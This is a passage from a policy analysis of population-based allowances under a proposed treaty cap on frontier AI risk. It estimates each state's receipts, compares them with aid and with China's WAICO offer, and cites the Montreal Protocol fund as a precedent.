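Defenders of population shares can reply that a formula would set each country's share, whereas aid donors have often favoured governments that vote with them at the UN. The United States could not offer the Maldives extra allowances for encouraging its neighbours to support the cap. Americans and Chinese would also receive allowances on the same terms as everyone else, which is not true of aid.

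This is a good reply to much of what happened after Copenhagen, but it would not have helped Bolivia or Ecuador. They lost money because they refused to join, and a state that refused to join the AI treaty would get no allowances either. The formula would protect only critics who joined. The frontier powers would also choose the formula. They could propose equal shares per state if they needed votes in the General Assembly, or equal shares per person if they mainly needed India. They could still offer aid on the side.

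A vote on the cap would do more to answer the charge that the shares buy acquiescence. The treaty could require the approval of most member states without frontier developers to set or raise the cap. Their agreement would be meaningful because they could withhold it. An independent estimate of the risk, published before the vote, would help governments judge whether the danger they were accepting was reasonable. However, a state that relied on income from selling allowances might favour a looser cap if that brought in more money.

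The frontier powers could also make a symbolic concession by stating in the treaty that their companies endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The experiments by Ginges and colleagues suggest this could matter to people whom money would offend. The statement would cost no money, but an American government that rejects global governance of AI would be unlikely to sign it.

Paying every state its share whether or not it signs would completely remove the charge of buying signatures, but it would also remove the incentive to sign. In the three-state example, South is $4 billion a year better off outside the treaty before any payment, and it would still be if it received its $6 billion either way.

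A compromise is possible because South needs only $4 billion of the $6 billion as a reason to join. The treaty could pay the other $2 billion unconditionally, as a debt to the people still at risk. Of the $4 billion, $3 billion could reimburse South for enforcing the rules, and few people would call reimbursement for inspectors and customs officers a bribe. South would then receive only $1 billion a year for agreeing. In a real negotiation the amounts would be harder to separate, and a government that hoped to build its own frontier AI would want far more than its enforcement costs.

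## What the shares would be worth, and to which states

In the three-state example, South had 60% of the world's people and so 60% of the allowances. No real state comes near that share. India would hold just under 18%, and Hungary, the median United Nations member by population, would hold about 0.12%. A market large enough to interest India's finance ministry could therefore be too small to interest most others.

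Nobody has sold an allowance for AI risk, so its value is a guess. The illustration below assumes that a year's allowances sell for $100 billion in total, or 1,000 allowances at the $100 million each used in the earlier examples. That is about $12 for each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. The populations come from Worldometer's *Population by country*, which uses UN estimates for 2026. The GDP percentages are rough because they use rounded recent figures.

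| State | Share of world population | Receipts if all allowances sell for $10 billion | Receipts at $100 billion | Receipts at $1 trillion | Receipts at $100 billion, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.79% | $1.8 billion | $17.8 billion | $178 billion | 0.4% |
| China | 17.02% | $1.7 billion | $17.0 billion | $170 billion | 0.1% |
| United States | 4.20% | $420 million | $4.2 billion | $42 billion | 0.01% |
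| Pakistan | 3.12% | $312 million | $3.1 billion | $31 billion | 0.8% |
| Nigeria | 2.92% | $292 million | $2.9 billion | $29 billion | 1% |
| Brazil | 2.57% | $257 million | $2.6 billion | $26 billion | 0.1% |
| DR Congo | 1.40% | $140 million | $1.4 billion | $14 billion | 2% |
| Barbados | 0.0034% | $340,000 | $3.4 million | $34 million | 0.05% |

These figures are the gross receipts each state would get if it sold every allowance it holds. They exclude what its own developers would have to spend on allowances and the cost of enforcing the cap.

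At $100 billion, the money would be noticeable in poor countries and trivial in richer ones such as Brazil. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its national income is no more than $1,135 per person, a threshold that *Climate Fairness and Growth* (Hale, Halling and colleagues, 2026) also uses. An extra $12 per person is about 1% of that. DR Congo's income is well below the threshold, so it would gain proportionally more.

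Comparing the allowances with foreign aid gives a different ranking. According to NationStat's *Net official development assistance and official aid received (current US$)*, India received $2.38 billion in aid in 2023, and its allowances would bring in more than seven times as much. Pakistan received $3.96 billion and Nigeria $3.60 billion, and each would earn about 80% of that from allowances. DR Congo received $4.35 billion and could earn a third of that. Yemen could earn an eighth of what it received in aid. For the states that rely most on aid, the allowances would therefore be a modest supplement.

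The supplement could also disappear if donors treated allowance income as a reason to give less. Cutting DR Congo's aid by a third would cancel its whole gain. Donors have recently cut aid even without that reason. According to preliminary figures from the OECD (2026), official aid fell 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record.

In a $10 billion market, each person's share would be worth $1.20. India would earn less than it received in aid in 2023, and DR Congo about 3% of what it received. A government with any serious doubt about the treaty would be very unlikely to accept foreign inspectors for such sums.

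A market of $1 trillion a year would be worth nearly six times all official aid. DR Congo would earn about a fifth of its GDP and Nigeria about a tenth, which few governments could ignore. Barbados would receive only $34 million. But the frontier powers would have far more reason to reject a treaty that cost their developers this much.

### Who would sell and who would buy

If developers in the United States and China used the whole cap, India would hold nearly 23% of the allowances that the rest of the world could sell. It would sell more than the next seven sellers combined (Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia).

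China's position depends on how much of the cap its developers use. Its population entitles it to 17%. If its developers used 10%, it would be the second-largest seller, collecting $7 billion a year in the $100 billion market. If they used 40% and American developers used the other 60%, China would have to buy allowances worth $23 billion, and American developers would have to buy almost $56 billion worth. American companies would then be sending other countries nearly twice the $29.0 billion that the US government gave in aid in 2025, by the OECD's figures.

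Some of this money would go to countries whose support doesn't depend on payments. Japan, for example, would earn slightly more from its allowances than DR Congo because it has slightly more people. But India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and DR Congo, whose support is still in doubt, would together receive about $27 billion.

### People and votes

Population shares are a poor way to win votes at the United Nations. The 97 least populous of its 193 members form a majority of the General Assembly but have about 285 million people, or 3.4% of the world's population. In the $100 billion market, they would receive about $3.4 billion in total, while India, with one vote, would receive $17.8 billion.

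The Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. If every member voted, that would take 129 votes. The 129 least populous members have about 727 million people, or 8.8% of the total, and would share $8.8 billion.

A majority is still possible. The 96 most populous members would receive nearly all the money, and most of them are developing countries. But that group also includes the United States, Japan and the larger European states. If several of those opposed the cap, its supporters would need votes from small countries, and the allowances would give those countries almost no reason to support it. Switzerland, Singapore and Norway, all in the less populous half, are also rich and would not change their foreign policy for $12 per person.

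The money is also poorly matched to the early need for enforcement. Malaysia would earn about $440 million and the United Arab Emirates about $140 million, but both could plausibly make more by hosting projects that the cap would forbid.

### Other ways to divide the allowances

If a treaty instead divided the same $100 billion equally among states, each UN member would get $518 million. A smaller change would be to guarantee every state at least 0.05% of the allowances. That would raise 67 members to $50 million a year each, and the others would give up about 2.3% of their allowances. The treaty could also favour poor countries, for instance by counting each person in a low-income country twice. The figures in the last row are approximate because they use a rough estimate of 8% for low-income countries' share of the world's population.

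| Rule | India | Nigeria | DR Congo | Barbados | The 97 least populous members together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | $17.8 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $3.4 million | $3.4 billion |
| Equal per state | $518 million | $518 million | $518 million | $518 million | $50.3 billion |
| Equal per person, with a 0.05% minimum | $17.4 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $50 million | $5.7 billion |
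| People in low-income countries count twice | $16.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.2 million | $3.5 billion |

Equal division among states would solve the problem of votes but create a worse one, because India would lose 97% of its income from the scheme and most of its reason to join. Barbados would receive about $1,800 per person and India 35 cents. Equal division would also violate the principle of equal treatment of people that made population shares attractive to Agarwal and Narain.

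The minimum share looks like the best bargain of the four. It would multiply Barbados's receipts by almost 15 and make the allowances worth something to more than a third of the UN's members, while India would lose about $400 million out of $17.8 billion. Tuvalu would get $50 million a year, or more than $5,000 per person. But critics who would call Barbados's original $3.4 million a token might call the minimum share a bribe, since the only reason to give small states the extra money is to win their votes.

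Weighting by poverty would nearly double DR Congo's receipts but reduce Nigeria's. Nigeria has very many poor people, but its national income is just high enough to keep it out of the low-income group. A treaty could avoid this by counting poor people instead of poor countries, or by paying individuals directly, but governments would then have an incentive to dispute the poverty statistics every year.

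A population-based rule must also specify when people are counted. DR Congo's population is growing by 3.2% a year, while China's is shrinking by 0.2%. At its current rate, DR Congo's population would double in 22 years. If the treaty froze shares at 2026 populations, DR Congo's allowances would then be worth $6 per person instead of $12, assuming the market stayed the same size. Annual updates would avoid this but slowly lower the share of every country whose population grows more slowly than the world's. The UN expects the world's population to reach about 9.6 billion by 2050, according to JIRCAS, a Japanese government research centre.

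### Population and need

The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein are the best-known critics of per-capita permits. In *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009), they argued that an allocation has to balance welfare and fairness against what states will accept, and that per-capita shares do this poorly. They thought insisting on per-capita shares might make a climate treaty impossible.

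Posner and Sunstein did not defend grandfathering on moral grounds. In a shorter paper, *Justice and Climate Change*, they concede that equal shares would benefit poor people much more than permits based on existing emissions. But they object that population is a crude way to identify the poor, if the aim is to help them. They would rather direct help with adapting to climate change to poor nations, or to poor people within them. The AI figures support their objection, since Japan would earn more than DR Congo and the United States would be entitled to three times as much as it.

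Sinden (2010), also a law professor, argues from ownership, not need, as Agarwal and Narain did. A rich shareholder gets the same dividend per share as a poor one, and people do not judge dividends by how well they relieve poverty. On this view, Japan's allowances are not a flaw in the scheme, because Japanese people have the same claim as Congolese people.

That reply is weaker for AI risk, where the prior claim is easier to dispute. A more practical reply is that targeted aid would do more for the poor per dollar but depends on donors, who gave far less in 2025. A poor country might reasonably prefer a badly targeted entitlement to well-targeted aid that donors could cut.

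In the treaty models, the payment needed to bring a state in depends on what the state would gain by staying out, so need and ownership are somewhat irrelevant when the shares are meant as an inducement. DR Congo is very poor, but it has no frontier developers and few prospects of hosting any soon, so it might join for a small sum. Malaysia is much richer and might want far more. Population doesn't measure what a state would gain by staying out, so a population rule is bound to overpay some governments and underpay others.

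### Why the value is uncertain

Finance ministers would discount all of these figures because the price of allowances is so uncertain. If the cap is higher than the risk developers would have created anyway, nobody needs to buy allowances and the price is zero. An oversupply of permits also caused the early price crash in the European carbon market. The few companies that build frontier AI could hold the price down as buyers, while India could push it up by withholding its allowances.

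Better safety would also reduce demand for permits. Under Christoph's risk multiplier, a developer that improved its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier from 1.5 to 1 would need a third fewer permits for the same training run. The multiplier is meant to reward such improvements, but they would reduce sellers' income. Sellers would also lose income, with no gain in safety, if developers split their work into pieces too small to need a permit, which Christoph lists among the problems a regulator would face.

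Tightening the cap could raise or lower a state's income. Suppose the cap falls from 1,000 allowances to 800. A state with 3% of the world's people would have 24 to sell instead of 30. At the old price of $100 million each, its income would drop from $3 billion to $2.4 billion. Its income would rise only if the price went above $125 million, which depends on how much developers would pay for the remaining allowances, and nobody knows that. If governments eventually lowered the cap to zero, the income would end, so a treaty that relied on it to keep states from leaving would need another incentive by then.

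The surplus itself may also shrink as the holders develop. There is no evidence on this for AI, but Hale and colleagues have studied it for carbon. They asked whether developing countries could reach rich-country incomes within an equal share of the emissions that the world can still afford. They covered 162 countries, leaving out offshore financial centres such as Barbados, and calculated for each one

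fair share = (share of world population × remaining carbon budget) + credit or debt from past emissions

The budget was 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which gives about an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The credit or debt compares a country's emissions since 1850 with what an equal share per person would have allowed, and older emissions count for less. Most rich countries have already emitted so much that their fair share is below zero.

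Hale and colleagues then estimated how emissions have grown with income since 1950. The link has weakened in advanced economies, where a 1% rise in income went with a rise of almost 0.9% in emissions per person in 1950 but less than 0.4% in 2022. In most other groups of countries, the link has grown stronger. The researchers used these estimates to project emissions to 2050 if poorer countries grew fast enough to reach advanced economies' average income in 2022.

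On that path, some countries would leave 180 billion tonnes unused, while others would need 1,073 billion tonnes more than they were entitled to. This shortfall consists of 586 billion for countries that have a positive share but would outgrow it, 282 billion in past debts, and 205 billion for the future growth of countries that are in debt but not yet advanced economies. The unused allocations would cover only about 17% of it. If every country could immediately adopt the technology of advanced economies, coverage would rise to 38%, but Hale and colleagues call such a sudden transfer implausible.

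A tighter budget of 400 billion tonnes shrinks the surplus further, to 13% of the shortfall. With 1,350 billion tonnes, enough for an even chance of staying below 2°C, the surplus rises to 82% of the shortfall, and to more than 100% with technology transfer. These figures compare only tonnes, and the study does not model a market or a price.

Every low-income country in the study could reach the target income and still have carbon allocations to spare. Many middle-income countries could not, and India could do so only with technology transfer. Under an AI cap, a country that looks like a large seller today may likewise need its whole share once it grows.

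The parallel with AI is loose. Economic growth has nearly always raised a poor country's emissions, but it does not by itself give a country a frontier AI company, and most countries will probably never have one. India is the most likely exception among the big sellers. If its developers used 10% of the cap, its receipts in the $100 billion market would fall from $17.8 billion to $7.8 billion, and at 18% it would become a buyer. DR Congo would probably remain a seller for decades, and it might earn more, because the price of allowances would tend to rise if India sold fewer.

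## What China offers developing states, and whether shares could compete

A government offered allowances would compare them with what it could get without accepting a cap. China makes the most visible alternative offer, which doesn't require recipients to limit AI development or admit inspectors. Since 2023 it has promised developing countries training, technology and a larger part in writing the rules for AI, and in July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body to coordinate the work.

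### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in October 2023. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, gives development and security equal weight and warns that AI's risks are hard to predict. It also calls for all countries to have equal rights, opportunities and rules in developing and governing AI.

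On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, a Chinese draft on international cooperation to build AI capacity. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. In March, the Assembly had adopted an American draft, Resolution 78/265. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, credit that resolution with linking AI governance to the digital divide and the needs of developing countries. The two rivals could easily support each other's texts because neither resolution required anyone to pay for computing power or slow down a company.

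China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. A Chinese official, Ma Zhaoxu, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join. Then 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending.

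The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes its stated aim as keeping AI development "beneficial, safe and fair" in *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more practical functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, none of which would limit what a frontier developer may do.

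What WAICO can require of its members and who will pay for it are less clear. The announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), lists no voting rules, budget or enforcement powers. WAICO is also outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out, so it has no right to UN funds or staff.

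China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify. Three days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still talking about getting the organisation started, according to Xinhua. The other members had therefore only signed the agreement, which is a lighter commitment than ratifying it, and the organisation had barely begun to work.

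### Who joined

The table uses the regional counts in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters story. The counts add up to 28, so they probably leave out China. The later signatories come from a notice by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), part of Fudan University in Shanghai.

| Region | Founding signatories, 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
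|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia, apart from China | 12, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

One more state had joined by mid-August, bringing the total to 38, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The total was still 38 in November, and China now calls all of them founding members.

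Five of the seven countries that would sell the most population shares after India are members of WAICO: Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia and Ethiopia. Together they would collect more than $12 billion a year in the $100 billion market. A campaign for population shares would therefore need support from governments that have already accepted something from China.

India did not sign, although many of its partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, did. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian magazine The Week, suggests that security concerns and geopolitical alignments may be the reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over future rules. Mexico, Colombia and Argentina apparently did not sign in July either, since Reuters named only three Latin American signatories.

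India can stay out of WAICO more easily than most. In 2024 it approved its own programme, the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, part of which subsidises GPUs for Indian researchers and companies. Each year, India's allowances would bring in 14 times the whole five-year budget in the $100 billion market, and more than that budget even in the $10 billion market. This could appeal to a government that wants its own models and distrusts China's organisation, provided that the treaty let India keep building.

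WAICO's 38 members make up a fifth of the United Nations. If every UN member voted, 65 votes would be enough to block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority, and WAICO's members would supply more than half of those if they voted together. They probably wouldn't always vote together. Brazil and Vietnam have their own quarrels with China, and joining a body that offers training is a weak reason to follow the body's host, China, on arms control or AI limits.

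### What China has promised and delivered

Xi pledged in Shanghai on 17 July that China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to 李's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), a state media report. He also pledged that China would set up centres for applying AI with six regional and multilateral groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and would help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

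The training pledge is small, at 1,000 places a year, some of them in seminars. That is seven per country if China spread them over about 140 developing countries. Even at a generous $20,000 per place, the whole programme would cost $100 million over five years. Pakistan alone would earn about 30 times that from its allowances in one year of the $100 billion market, and three times that in the $10 billion market.

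China Economic Review and Xinhua both report the training pledge, but ChinaTechNews notes that nobody has independently confirmed the figure. The five-year period has barely begun, and there are no published totals for people trained. Xi's pledges also don't specify an amount of computing power, which is what poor countries most obviously lack. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States.

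The best-documented delivery is a weather forecasting system in Djibouti, a small country on the Horn of Africa. China donated a first version in July 2025 and formally handed over an improved one a year later. The newer version forecasts weather up to three days ahead and updates every six hours, at a resolution of three kilometres instead of nine. China expected it to enter service by the end of 2026. These details come from Feng and Zhang's *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times. If the system works as described, it could save lives in storms, but it would not help Djibouti build or test a general-purpose AI model.

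Officials from member states have mostly spoken about what they expect. In October, China Daily quoted Pakistan's representative in Geneva, who hoped that WAICO would help spread modern technology to developing countries, and cited a minister from Laos who praised China for amplifying those countries' voices. Both were speaking to Chinese state media, and neither described anything the organisation had yet supplied.

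Bilal Habib Qazi, a research analyst in Islamabad, gives a more detached view in Asia Times (2026). He thinks the offer addresses a real gap, because developing countries have had few ways to shape the rules of AI. He also sees conventional great-power diplomacy behind it, through which China is gaining influence over standards. He would judge the offer by whether the training and technology arrive on the promised scale, which will take years to find out.

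### Chinese models

China's most useful offer may be the strong AI models whose weights several of its companies already publish for anyone to download. Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded more than three billion times in six months, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face cited by ChinaTechNews. The comparable figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. By China's own count, its open models have had more than 10 billion downloads.

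Downloads are a poor measure of adoption. One company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a university can serve a whole city from a single copy. Published totals also don't show how many downloads came from developing countries. The totals are still good evidence that Chinese models are widely available. Azamat Karamatov, who heads Uzbekistan's state technology park, told the Global Times that open models help start-ups and universities build products faster.

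The largest open models are hard to use because they need so much hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory would require at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving users would take more memory. Many organisations in poor countries would therefore have to rent access.

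Rented access to Kimi K3 was cheap compared with its American rivals. Feng and Zhang report that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Claude Fable 5.

In the $100 billion market, each person's share is worth about $12, which equals that saving on roughly 340,000 tokens, or about 250,000 English words. This threshold is the same for India as for Barbados because the share and the saving are both measured per person. If a cap somehow removed cheap Chinese models from the market, a country whose people used more than this on average would lose more than it gained. Few poor countries are likely to be near that level today, but a country whose offices and schools relied on AI agents could easily pass it.

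A cap would leave existing models available, but Chinese developers would need allowances to cover the risk of new ones, and might publish fewer models or charge more for them. Developing states would then be worse off as AI users, even while they earned money by selling allowances.

China could also end this supply without a treaty. By August 2026 it was considering restrictions on foreign access to Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). China could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, but a country that depended on new versions, or on renting the largest models, would be much more exposed.

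### Whether China would want population shares

China has taken no public position on dividing a cap on AI risk by population, but the idea would suit its past statements. Xi said in Shanghai that the world must avoid "creating new historical injustice in AI", and Chinese negotiators have long argued in climate talks that emissions should be counted per person. By championing equal shares per person, China could present itself as the defender of poorer countries and the United States as the main obstacle.

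The rule would also cost China less than it would cost the United States. If American developers used 60% of the cap and Chinese developers 40%, China's population share would cover more than two-fifths of what its companies needed, while the American share would cover only 7% of what American companies needed. Much of China's payments for the rest could go to fellow WAICO members such as Pakistan and Indonesia, so China could more easily present them as support for partners.

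On a more sceptical reading, China would resist any cap that bound its developers, however the shares were divided. Its companies are trying to catch up with American ones, and a cap could keep them behind. China also gains influence by supplying developing states with models and training, which it can do without a cap. States that already receive this help have less reason to accept inspections in return for allowances.

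China's statements on limits fit this second reading better. Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", but the means he described were laws, application standards and ethical guidelines, which a government can adopt without limiting the total risk. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was probably objecting to American chip controls, but the same objection could apply to a cap justified by catastrophic risk.

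A Chinese position paper on cyber governance, released six days after the speech, went further, claiming that countries have "the right to independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development", according to ChinaTechNews. A binding cap would narrow that right for every state, including China. In June, a Chinese official had also rejected "closed and exclusive development models", China Daily reported.

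In all these statements, equality means equal freedom to develop AI and equal access to its benefits, whereas population shares would divide a restriction equally. China could adopt that idea later, especially if the United States accepted a cap first, and the Chinese ambassador's call at the Security Council for shared governance left that possibility open. So far, though, China's statements offer very little support for any cap, and no more for one with equal shares.

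### When the two offers compete

Chinese aid would not necessarily make allowances less attractive. If China helps a state equally inside and outside the treaty, the help leaves the state's decision unchanged. The result is different if a state loses the help by joining:

payoff inside + allowance income ≥ payoff outside + value of the help lost by joining

In the three-state example, income from allowances left South $2 billion a year better off inside the treaty than outside. South would therefore stay in unless it lost more than $2 billion a year in Chinese help by doing so. At the invented price of $20,000 per place, the whole training programme is worth only $20 million a year. But China could also threaten to cut off loans, trade or access to its best models, which are worth much more than the training.

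China would have little reason to make that threat if it had joined the cap, and a cap without China would fail for other reasons. The two offers are therefore most likely to compete while governments are negotiating. An Ethiopian or Indonesian minister with a small staff might prefer to spend time securing a regional AI centre rather than negotiating over shares. China could also use WAICO meetings to organise the members against a draft it disliked.

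The table compares what a typical developing state could expect from each.

| | China's present offer | A population-based share of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Models are available now, and the training places run to 2031 | Nothing until a treaty takes effect |
| Certainty | China can change its pledges, but cannot recall downloaded models | A treaty fixes the share, but the price is unknown |
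| Usefulness | Skills, models and warning systems, with little cash | Cash for any purpose, but no guarantee of chips or expertise |
| Conditions | No cap or inspections, but a risk of dependence on Chinese suppliers | Enforcement at home, probably with foreign inspectors |
| Voice | Membership of WAICO, with no published voting rules | None, unless the treaty adds a vote |

China's offer has a clear advantage in timing. A government facing an election in three years can show voters a weather system or returning trainees, but not income from a treaty that nobody has drafted. The wait also matters because AI is changing quickly, and skills learned this year may help a country benefit from it while negotiators still disagree about how to measure risk.

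Population shares would bring in more money than China's offers, at least for populous states and in a large market. They would also be harder for one foreign government to withdraw. Neither advantage would mean much to Dominica, which has fewer than 70,000 people and would earn less than $1 million a year from its share. Dominica lies in the path of hurricanes, so a few training places and a storm-warning system could easily be worth more to it.

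The conditions attached to the two offers are harder to compare, because China's may appear only later. A country that builds its public services on Chinese models, and trains its engineers to maintain them, will find it hard to switch. Cai and Guan recommend that developing countries insist on contract terms that prevent this lock-in, which suggests that even scholars in Shanghai take the danger seriously. A government would at least see the burdens of enforcing a cap when it signed.

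Both offers do little to give developing countries a voice. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO provides seats, and the state newspaper Economic Daily presents it as an answer to developing countries' severe under-representation in AI governance. But a seat in a Chinese-led organisation with no known power over frontier companies gives a country little influence over the risk. Cai and Guan argue that getting countries to sign is the easy part, and that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate purchases and obtain computing power.

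Their report also divides developing countries into four types, which would probably respond to shares differently. Most African Union members put development first and might value the income. ASEAN members try to balance competing rules, so they could accept a cap without leaving WAICO. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want technological autonomy, so the right to use an allowance may matter more to them than the right to sell it. Pacific and Caribbean states rely heavily on outside institutions and have too few people to earn much.

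### American and European offers

The United States has responded mainly by organising supply chains. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding framework for securing critical minerals, chips and AI models. Six of its seven founders were high-income partners of the United States: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026. A separate American "AI Opportunity Statement" attracted 35 countries in June.

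Pax Silica offers something only to developing countries that have minerals, factories or useful locations and want investment in them. It could appeal to DR Congo, for example. The American government also promotes exports of complete AI packages, from chips to applications, under a programme that began in 2025. These packages may be the most attractive offer for a state that wants frontier capability, since American companies still lead and Chinese ones are short of advanced chips. But the buyer has to pay, and the American government can restrict exports later.

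American officials have also tried to make countries choose between the American and Chinese coalitions. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August. An American official told Reuters that countries that joined China's framework would lose their place in Washington's, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Drafts Ultimatum for Allies Joining China's AI Bloc* (2026).

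Kazakhstan had already joined both WAICO, which its president praised in Shanghai, and the American declaration on supply chains, which its government signed. Other developing states will probably try to do the same, since they gain when two suppliers compete. This is mildly encouraging for population shares, because a government could add them to what it already receives. But the prospects for shares are worse if the United States treats every agreement that includes China as a rival camp, because a global cap would have to include both countries.

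European offers are more scattered. The European Union's Global Gateway, a plan to mobilise up to €300 billion of investment abroad between 2021 and 2027, covers digital infrastructure, energy, transport, health and education. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects, mainly in Africa. The EU has also influenced other countries through its AI Act, which foreign companies must follow to sell in Europe. Cai and Guan think the law puts pressure on developing countries to adopt rules written elsewhere.

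None of these programmes compensates a country for accepting a limit on frontier AI. Faster AI progress would make several of them more valuable to recipients by bringing better models and cheaper services. Governments that have built their plans around such programmes may come to see a cap as a threat, unless the frontier powers guarantee them access to AI as well as a share of the permits.

### How to tell whether shares could win over a member

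Pakistan would be a good test because it belongs to WAICO and would earn a meaningful sum from allowances. Ishaq Dar signed the WAICO agreement two months before he set out his conditions for pacing at the Security Council. A Pakistani vote for a General Assembly resolution supporting population shares would show little, because Pakistan would give up nothing by casting it and might please China.

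There would be better evidence that Pakistan wanted the shares if it publicly agreed to admit inspectors to its data centres in return for allowances before China decided whether to join. Once China had decided, it would be hard to tell whether Pakistan wanted the shares or was following Beijing. A commitment made while China opposed the cap would be stronger evidence still, because Pakistan would be risking a relationship worth far more to it than the training places.

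Even that would not show whether the shares or the prospect of a safer world had attracted these states. Negotiators could find out by offering several WAICO members a choice between two versions of a treaty, with the same cap and inspections. One version would give them allowances, and the other would give them computing power, training and model access of the same estimated value. If Indonesia, Ethiopia and Pakistan accepted the first version and refused the second, the case for population shares would be much stronger. If they preferred the second, the treaty would have to provide more of what China already offers.

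## Whether past inducements brought states into binding limits

Nobody can offer Indonesia or Pakistan that choice until a draft treaty exists, but governments have used similar inducements in other negotiations. The closest precedents are a fund that paid developing countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals, surplus emission permits Russia received under the Kyoto Protocol, nuclear technology for states that renounced nuclear weapons, and vaccines for countries that share samples of dangerous germs. The ozone fund worked very well, though money was only part of the offer.

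### Paying to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). The treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to comply and a vague promise of help.

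China and India refused to join on those terms. Together they had about 35% of the world's people, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites a projection that growing use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four joined and kept to the delayed schedule. These countries could therefore have undone the treaty, which gave them far more bargaining power than most developing states have over frontier AI today.

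In London in June 1990, governments improved the offer by setting up an interim Multilateral Fund of $160 million for three years, which could grow by up to $80 million when more countries joined, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The text named no country, but Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told the meeting that two of the states still outside the protocol had over a third of the world's people, which could only mean China and India. Britain likewise pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

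The fund would cover "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. It could pay to convert a refrigerator factory or buy a patent, but it would not give governments money for general spending.

Countries that stayed out also faced trade restrictions. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. The treaty provided for further bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. In the treaty models' terms, the fund raised a country's payoff from joining, and the bans lowered its payoff from staying out.

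At the end of the London meeting, China's delegate promised to recommend ratification and India's to recommend signature. China joined in 1991. India joined on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*. Seventeen countries joined in roughly the first year after London, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

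Pfluger considers the payments the main reason China and India ratified, but the two governments had different motives. China wanted to keep its export markets and obtain substitute chemicals, and its environment agency expected to gain authority by running the projects. India was much more reluctant. Its officials blamed rich countries for the damage and feared "green imperialism", in which Indian firms would depend on foreign chemicals. They eventually decided that joining was the best way to get help and avoid the trade bans.

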